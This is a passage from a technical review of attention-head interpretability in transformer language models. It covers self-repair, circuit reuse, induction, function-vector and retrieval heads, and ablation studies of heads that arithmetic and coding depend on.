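where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 to the logit and removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much between heads and between tokens that no single percentage describes it. Occasionally the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

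Some of this compensation involves no backup at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the factor falls to some smaller S′ and everything else in the stream counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

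Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so rescaling offsets over a third of the drop even though no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Cancellation is another mechanism. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but they differ from prompt to prompt.

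Attention heads can cancel one another in the same way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers lowers the logit of a word when earlier layers already predict it and it has appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the name movers are removed, the two negative heads have much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this change and found that the backup heads work differently.

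The backup heads may be more than spares. Rushing and Nanda found that they also copy names in ordinary text, and that they began copying when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The two researchers tentatively suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. This would not apply to every head, since other heads do not seem to compensate when previous-token or induction heads are removed.

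Self-repair makes the three name movers look almost irrelevant when judged by the 5% drop, although they write most of the answer in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda note that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom hides the most important ones, but it can put borderline heads on the wrong side of a cutoff. They also suggest that self-repair may help explain why Michel and colleagues could remove so many heads one at a time with little loss in performance.

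### The same heads in a second task

Wang and colleagues' three criteria do not test whether a circuit is specific to its task, because they involve only one task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) added a second task in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first reproduced the name circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model, and then traced the circuit for a task called Colored Objects. The prompt gives one solved example, then describes, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

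Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total and shared 25 of them (78%). In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads find the repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ in the middle, where the name task uses three inhibition heads and a negative mover to rule out the wrong name. The colour task instead uses three "content gatherer" heads, which pass on which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped these three from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers had no clear effect.

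Some pairs of tasks share fewer components. The circuit for choosing a later year than the one in the prompt had 18 components, of which only three were also in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit.

GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time on the colour task, although it always chose one of the three colours in the question. The three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% with no new mistakes.

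The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so it is not a practical repair. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was almost bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the three inhibition heads was more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads responded as the name circuit predicts, attending less to the wrong colours and contributing about three times as much to the right answer. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore worked in a task where the model had not been using it properly. This is a form of portability, although the researchers had to supply the correct input.

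These results suggest that a head is better described as a unit for an operation, such as copying a word from the prompt, than as a unit for a task. The mover heads copy names in one task and colours in the other. McDougall and colleagues provide further support from ordinary web text, where copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of their negative head's effect on the model's predictions. On this view, a model can perform two tasks through different pathways made largely of the same heads.

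Even so, a head's operation is not always fixed. Induction heads usually help continue a repeated sequence, but in the name task they supply a position. The negative movers in GPT-2 small attend to both names, while the one in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name and so helps the model. A head's contribution depends partly on what other heads have written into the residual stream.

### One task, several circuits

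A model may process what a researcher considers a single task in more than one way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with four tasks in GPT-2 small and two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote variants of each task, for example by adding a third person to the name task, making sentences passive, or replacing names with letters. For each variant, they used a form of attribution patching to find the most important 5% of connections between components. They then tested whether that circuit also worked on another variant, and counted a failure only when the shortfall was larger than random variation would explain.

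| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which item is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of name-task variants did. Wang and colleagues' circuit may therefore describe how the model handles their sentence templates, not how it identifies indirect objects in general.

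Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other. Some one-way failures were large, however. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item, where a score of 1 matches the full model.

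Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can score high on faithfulness even when it combines different mechanisms. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on the box task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mix of both kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Someone who saw only those last two scores could easily conclude that the tasks share a mechanism.

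Their proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups prompts by which connections matter for each one and then finds a circuit for each group. The method separated prompts from different tasks without using task labels. It also largely separated variants of the same task in the seven clearest pairs. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so it remains unclear how many mechanisms a typical task involves.

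### Training with supervision at every layer

Backups raise the possibility that ordinary training produces modular heads and then hides them behind redundancy. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, argues that a different training objective can expose them. A standard language model learns only from the predictions of its final layer. Kerce trained a six-layer model to predict the next token from every layer, using the loss

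$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{final} + 0.1\sum_{\ell=0}^{4}\frac{\ell+1}{6}\,\mathcal{L}_{\ell}$$

where 𝓛_ℓ is the prediction loss at layer ℓ. A control model had the same architecture but learned only from the final layer. Both models also had learned gates on their heads and kept each token's original vector separate from later additions, so the control was not a standard transformer either. Kerce then removed pairs of heads from each model. The table shows the change in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points.

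| Behaviour | Test cases | Supervised at every layer | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving capital letters | 8 | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Resolving gendered pronouns | 16 | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Resolving pronouns that need world knowledge | 50 | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

The ratios range from about 5 to 23, but they come from few test cases. The ratio of 23 compares two averages that are both statistically indistinguishable from zero. A chart in the same paper shows the capitalisation effect as 2.7 points instead of 11.4, and the largest effect in that chart, 3.3 points, is for the control. More convincingly, the effects on the 50 world-knowledge questions varied more in the supervised model, with a standard deviation of 6.32 points against 0.63 in the control, so removing the heads changed many more of the supervised model's predictions.

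Kerce interprets this as modularity that redundancy had masked. The experiment does not establish that, because the two models were trained separately, and heads in the same location need not do the same job in both. The heads were also in the last layer, so no later heads could take over their work. The control model may instead have been less modular from the start, with the work spread across more heads. Kerce's results are better evidence that the training objective can change how much a model depends on particular heads.

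GPT-2 small is a clearer example of how specialised heads can go unnoticed in an ordinarily trained model. Judged by ablation alone, its name mover heads looked dispensable, because backup heads took over when they were removed. Path patching in the intact model showed that the name movers copy names, but they don't form a module for the whole task.

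## Heads that copy, retrieve and signal the task

The induction heads in GPT-2's name circuit also work on ordinary text, where they help the model continue sequences that have appeared before. Researchers have found induction heads in many language models, along with retrieval heads and function-vector heads. Retrieval heads copy facts from long documents, and function-vector heads carry information about the task that a prompt demonstrates. Function-vector heads are the strongest candidates for an internal signal that selects a task, and so for the start of a task-specific pathway.

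### Induction heads

Suppose a model splits the name "Dursleys" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". The name has appeared once, and the text has now reached a second "urs". An induction head predicts the next token with help from another head:

1. At the first "leys", a previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded that the token before it was "urs".
2. At the second "urs", the induction head looks for a position whose preceding token was "urs", and its attention lands on the first "leys".
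3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit of "leys".

Induction heads follow the same rule for any tokens A and B: after A B … A, predict B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies them by running a model on a random sequence of tokens followed by a repeat of that sequence. The model cannot have memorised the sequence, so a head that attends to the right earlier token and makes the model more likely to predict it must be following the rule.

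Researchers call a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt *in-context learning*. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the gap in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, the gap rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there regardless of model size. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change occurred in one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head.

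Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key from the position before it:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a learned number and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can find the token after an earlier "urs" without help from another layer. One-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small models with no MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

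The evidence is weaker for large models, where the researchers had no ablations and as few as 15 snapshots of training. They acknowledge that something else, such as a general ability to combine layers, may have emerged in the same period and produced both changes. Their measure of in-context learning covers any improvement in prediction over a long text. It does not test whether a model can infer a task from a few examples, which is what most researchers now mean by the term.

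### Function vectors

A prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then end with "clean". To answer "dirty", the model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

They first ran the model on many ten-example prompts for a task t and recorded each head's average output at the final token, ā^t. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small", which made the task hard to infer. They then ran the model on a shuffled prompt p̃ and replaced one head's output a with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer y:

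$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y. This is a denoising experiment, so a high score does not mean that the model needs the head. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over tasks and kept the best heads as a set 𝒜, which had 10 members in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and 100 in the largest Llama 2. They summed these heads' average outputs for one task to get its *function vector*:

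$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

Finally, they added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French. It covers only questions the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples (%) | With vector (%) | No examples (%) | With vector (%) |
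|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After text of the form 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it. With the French vector, it explained "daily" as "tous les jours". This is good evidence that the vectors work in new contexts, but only for tasks that the model had inferred from examples. Moving head activations failed in Quirke's experiments with explicit instructions, which is a reason not to extend the conclusion further.

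A vector could produce such results just by making certain words more likely, such as the names of capitals. To test this, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that promoted the same words by the same amounts. On opposites, a substitute matching the top 100 words scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the real vector. A substitute matching the entire vocabulary scored 39.6% on opposites, but only 29.0% on capital cities, where the real vector scored 83.2%. Function vectors also had almost no effect when added in the last layers, where promoting words directly should still work. The vector seems to start a computation that later layers carry out.

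Some vectors can be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for giving the first country's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector should make the model give the last country's capital. It scored 60%, compared with 32% for GPT-J given ten examples. But the same method scored only 6% on translating the last item into French, compared with 45% for ten examples. Selecting an item and transforming it are therefore separable for some tasks but not all.

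The heads stay largely the same from task to task while the vector they write changes, so these results do not show that each task has its own heads. Averaging the scores over tasks favours heads that many tasks share, but much the same heads scored highest when Todd and colleagues broke the scores down by task.

### Removing induction heads and function-vector heads separately

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two competing explanations of in-context learning, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both measures and took the top 2% on each. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile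 for induction. This makes it easy to mistake the effects of one kind of head for those of the other.

Yin and Steinhardt first mean-ablated the highest-scoring induction heads or function-vector heads, removing between 1% and 20% of all heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, with ten examples per prompt. Removing either kind lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads lowered it the most.

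They then repeated the experiment, but when they removed induction heads, they left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot. The earlier damage from removing induction heads had probably come from heads that scored highly on both measures. In the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally, which may be one reason why experiments on small models had pointed to induction heads.

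The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gap in loss between early and late tokens. In models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. Together, the two measures come close to a double dissociation, but it is between two ways of using a prompt: continuing its text and inferring a task from its examples.

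### Heads that cause a task and heads that represent it

A signal that selects the task "give the opposite" should ideally be the same however the question is asked. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors still worked with 20 other prompt templates, but these changed only labels and punctuation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the prompts more, testing seven relations, such as opposites and cause and effect, with open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

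They ranked the heads in four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, by Todd and colleagues' causal score and by how consistently each head represents a relation across formats. For the second ranking, they calculated how similar a head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with a table containing 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for the rest. For example, a head scores highly if its outputs for English and French questions about opposites are similar to each other but different from its outputs for questions about plurals.

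The two rankings shared few of their top 20 heads, with one, none, four and one in common in the four models. The function vectors depended heavily on question format. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal, or unrelated in direction, when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means an identical direction.

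Opiełka and colleagues also summed the outputs of the format-independent heads to make *concept vectors*. They tested both kinds of vector on ambiguous prompts that mixed examples of opposites and of translation into French. For "salty", the 70-billion-parameter model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for opposites.

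| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for sweet. The function vector therefore included the language and layout of the answer as well as the relation. The concept vector was more consistent, but its effects were usually smaller. It did almost nothing when the prompt had no examples, so it could strengthen a task the model had already detected but could not start one.

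It is unclear whether the model uses the format-independent heads in normal operation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the task before other heads execute it, or may only be a backup. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes another set of heads that produce task representations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, again largely separate from the function-vector heads. So a model may represent a task in several places at once. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, the same function-vector heads still had the strongest effects, even though the information they carried differed by format.

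### Retrieval heads

A model answering a question about a long document has to find the relevant passage and reproduce part of it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that do this. They hid one sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model a question about the needle. One needle recommended a sandwich in a sunny Dolores Park as the top activity for visitors to San Francisco.

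A head copies a token, by their definition, if the model is producing a token from the needle and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. The *retrieval score* of a head h is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set that the head copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called it a retrieval head if its average reached 0.1. In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% scored zero.

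The score describes where heads attend, so Wu and colleagues also masked heads to test whether the models needed them. When they masked the top 50 retrieval heads, roughly 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on new needle tests. Masking 50 random heads had a much weaker effect. With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, the models often recalled part of the needle. As the researchers masked more, the models increasingly made up fluent but false answers, such as going to the beach.

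They then tested one model, Mistral 7B, on other tasks. Masking retrieval heads lowered its score on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads also hurt performance on mathematics and general-knowledge questions when the model wrote out its reasoning first, but had little effect when it answered the same questions immediately. This contrast is useful evidence that the heads have a specific function. They mattered when the model had to refer back to its prompt, presumably including its own earlier reasoning, but not when it could answer from memory. Most retrieval heads also don't depend on one language. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, found that roughly half of a model's retrieval heads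 serve all five languages they tested.

The small share of retrieval heads may partly reflect how designers divide up attention. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained 0.6-billion-parameter models that differed only in the number and width of their heads. The models had 96, 48 or 24 heads able to attend to the whole text, and averaged 7.0, 8.3 and 6.3 retrieval heads respectively. Although the number of available heads fell by three-quarters, the number of retrieval heads hardly changed, so their share rose from 7% to 26%. The model with the widest heads was also the best at retrieval.

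### When heads specialise

Induction heads appear very early in training. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found that induction heads and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in three models with about a billion active parameters. Yin and Steinhardt found similar timing in seven Pythia models, where induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or 0.7% of training. Function-vector heads emerged at around step 16,000, or 11%, and continued to strengthen until the end.

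Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early and then declined as their function-vector scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector head become an induction head, and they suggest that learning induction helps the model reach the more complex function-vector mechanism. This cannot fully explain how function-vector heads form, because some never had a high induction score.

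Retrieval heads also form before developers train a model on long texts. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its later versions, but below 0.1 between model families. In Tokui and colleagues' models, nearly all the retrieval heads found after training on 4,096-token texts were still retrieval heads after further training on 262,144-token texts.

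Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed individual heads in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. The *local learning coefficient* measures how tightly the training loss constrains a model's weights. Its estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\right]$$

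where w* are the model's current weights, w are nearby weights drawn at random with a preference for low loss, ℓ_n is the loss on n texts, and β is a scaling setting. If many small changes leave the loss almost unchanged, the coefficient is low. The researchers refined it by varying only one head's weights, or by measuring the loss on only one kind of text.

The heads had similar curves at the start of training and then diverged. An algorithm that grouped the curves by shape produced groups that matched the heads' types, such as previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorise common phrases. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule ended with lower coefficients than heads that memorise. The two induction heads ended with almost the same coefficient on general text, but one was clearly higher on computer code. Removing that head did the most harm to predictions involving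 punctuation and special characters. Two heads that perform the same operation had therefore begun to specialise by type of text. However, the model was very small, and the researchers trust the order of their estimates more than the exact values.

Xu used a different signal, which needs no labels. For each head, Xu collected its outputs on many prompts and calculated the *participation ratio*:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

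The σ_i are the singular values of the outputs, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction. If the outputs vary equally in k directions, the ratio is k. A head that writes the same thing for every prompt has a ratio near 1. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories, some of which stated a secret code and later asked for it. In four first-layer heads, the ratio rose from about 2 to over 20 as the model learned to recall the code. The table shows the effect of removing these heads from the trained model.

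| Heads removed | Correct codes (%) | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 1.706 |
| The four identified heads | 15.1 | 1.823 |
| The most important of the four | 59.6 | 1.725 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9 | 3.963 |

The four heads were far more important than the control heads for the code, but only slightly more important for ordinary text. Because the comparison covers both heads and tasks, this is strong evidence of specificity, though for an artificial task that was frequent in training.

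Xu repeated the training from five other random starting points, and the signal picked out a different set of heads each time. The runs may differ less than this suggests, because the signal can miss important heads. In one of the new runs, removing the four heads it had picked, all in late layers, lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing the first run's four heads instead lowered it to 25.1%, so the signal had missed heads that mattered just as much. (A chart in the same paper conflicts with this result, showing no effect from such swaps.) The two models had still learned to do the task differently, since removing all 32 heads in the last two layers barely affected the first run.

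Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads have an identifiable specialised function in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. This figure depends heavily on the method. Xu tried to classify only the top-ranked 21% of heads in each model, so the share could not exceed 21%, and most of those heads matched one of six simple attention patterns. Half of the 28 classified heads in the smallest model attend mainly to their own position. With another method, the share in three larger models ranged from 4.7% to 27.3%.

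### Operations shared by many tasks

Outside Xu's artificial task, the evidence suggests that heads specialise in operations, as GPT-2's mover heads do. Induction heads help continue repeated text of any kind. Retrieval heads help with finding hidden sentences, answering questions about news articles and reasoning step by step. Researchers can predict whether removing them will impair performance on a task from whether the task requires copying from the prompt, which would not be possible if the heads were specific to a subject or a task.

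A shared head can also have opposite effects in different tasks. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which oppose it. One head lowered the correct answer's logit in two rule-following tasks but supported the correct answer in a task about opposites, where removing the head lowered that logit.

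Function vectors are closer to being task-specific than the heads that write them. The same heads produce the vectors for opposites and capital cities, yet the two vectors make a model do different things. This is a form of routing by the model's own activations. The two tasks could still use separate pathways further on, because the vector only starts the task and later parts of the model have to carry it out. Todd and colleagues' experiments do not identify those parts or establish whether opposites and capitals use different ones.

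## Small sets of heads that arithmetic and coding depend on

To find the parts of a model that carry out a task, researchers can search for the heads whose removal damages performance on it. Bair and colleagues did this for mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, removing five heads lowered the score on mathematics problems by about half or more, while the average score on general benchmarks fell by no more than 1.3 points.

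### Finding the heads by removing random groups

The simplest search is greedy: remove each head in turn, keep the removal that does the most damage, and repeat. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so choosing five this way takes about 5,120 tests of the model. Bair and colleagues used 100. Their method comes from *compressed sensing*, a family of techniques for reconstructing a signal from a few measurements when most of its entries are close to zero. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, the search in this model works as follows:

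1. Choose 100 random groups of heads, each with about 2% of the model's heads, or roughly 20. Balance the groups so that every head appears in about the same number of them, which here is two.
2. For each group, set the outputs of its heads to zero and record the model's accuracy on 100 problems.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the accuracy from which heads were missing.
4. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

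The regression is a *Lasso*, which includes a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\;\frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here y lists the accuracies from the M tests, β₀ is the baseline accuracy, and Φ is a table with a 1 wherever a test removed a head and a 0 elsewhere. Each entry of x is the estimated change in accuracy from removing one head, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

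The method makes two assumptions. *Sparsity* means that only a few heads matter much to the task. *Additivity* means that removing several heads lowers performance by about the sum of their separate effects, so the regression can treat any interaction between heads as noise.

Self-repair violates the second assumption. If two heads compensate for each other, the damage appears only when both are removed. With 2% of heads removed at random, a given pair is removed together in 1 of every 2,500 tests (0.02²), so the search would almost never find such a pair.

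*ProxySPEX* (2025) describes a search that does estimate interactions between heads. On history questions in the same 8-billion-parameter model, it was better than a Lasso at choosing which heads to keep, and interactions within a layer accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers. Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K. Without the five heads that *ProxySPEX* found, using 500 tests and searching only three layers, the model scored 41.9 points lower. Without the heads that their own method found, using 300 tests across all layers, it scored 41.1 points lower. The effects of heads probably don't simply add up in general, but assuming that they do seems accurate enough to find heads with large individual effects.

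### Results for mathematics

The table shows the average loss, in percentage points, over three searches with different random seeds. The general score averages four benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC Challenge (science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

| Model | Intact GSM8K score (%) | Loss on GSM8K | Share of score lost (%) | Loss on general score |
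|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 51 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 73 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 50 | 0.7 |

Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by only 6.0 points, so these losses depend on which heads are removed. The ablation method made little difference. Mean ablation of the mathematics heads, which replaces their outputs with their average, still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so most of the damage comes from losing information about the particular problem.

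Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate abilities more strongly in a few heads, because larger models lose more points without those heads. The table gives little support for this. Small models have fewer points to lose, and in the Llama models the loss as a share of the intact score grows as the models get smaller. Five heads are also a larger fraction of the heads in a small model.

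In at least the two larger Llama models, the heads found with one dataset also matter for another. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the heads found with GSM8K word problems lowered the score on Arithmetic, a dataset of plain calculations, by 60.2 points, and removing the heads found with Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the Arithmetic score from 68.3% to 14.7%. In the 1-billion-parameter model, however, the score fell only from 51.7% to 49.7%, so that model hardly needs its GSM8K heads for plain calculations.

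### Two heads that move the operands

Two heads, L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16, counting from zero) and L15H13, account for most of the loss in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing only these two lowers the model's GSM8K score by 35 points. Every search, including the greedy ones, that Bair and colleagues list for mathematics in this model found both heads.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already identified both heads in the earlier Llama 3 8B by activation patching. When the model completes "226 − 68 =", L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second, and a third head, L2H2, to the minus sign. Each head copies what it attends to to the final position. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) reports a similar division between heads that attend to numbers and heads that attend to symbols or words such as "plus".

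Heads can be necessary for arithmetic without being sufficient because they bring the numbers together, while other parts of the model calculate the answer. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes at every layer and position and could read the answer accurately only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards. There, neurons in the MLP blocks apply many rough rules. One neuron, for example, makes results between 150 and 180 more likely in subtraction problems. The correct answer becomes the most likely because many such rules raise its likelihood at once.

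In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little information needs to move between tokens for arithmetic. They restricted Llama 3 8B so that the final token could read from the numbers only in layers 15 and 16, and it still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model got right. Those layers contain 64 heads, and accuracy was still 95.5% after the researchers removed 59 of them. Of the remaining five, L16H21 attended to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L15H3 to the third. But the restricted model failed almost completely when the same kind of sum appeared in a short story about cookies or in a line of Python, so these tasks need additional routes through the model.

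L16H21 and L15H13 therefore resemble GPT-2's mover heads. They fetch operands, an operation that many mathematics problems require. They probably matter for GSM8K because the model writes out its working, which contains many small calculations. Quirke tested the separate question of whether such heads carry an operation that still works in another prompt.

L2H2 is in none of the top-five lists for mathematics, although Nikankin and colleagues found that it helps with all four arithmetic operators. They needed six heads to reproduce the model's addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. A search for the heads whose removal does the most damage can therefore find some important parts of a circuit and miss others.

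### Code, swearing and rhyming

Bair and colleagues measured coding with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. They wrote their own prompts for swearing and rhyming. The table shows the average number of points lost after removing the five heads found for each ability, with the standard deviation across searches.

| Model | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 ± 3.8 | 80.0 ± 6.0 | 18.3 ± 4.5 |
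| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.4 ± 5.9 | 36.0 ± 16.0 | 20.1 ± 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 73.0 ± 25.0 | 32.7 ± 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 32.6 ± 30.2 | 30.1 ± 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.9 ± 4.1 | 61.2 ± 29.7 | 27.7 ± 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 49.0 ± 4.3 | 21.8 ± 7.2 | 17.4 ± 1.3 |

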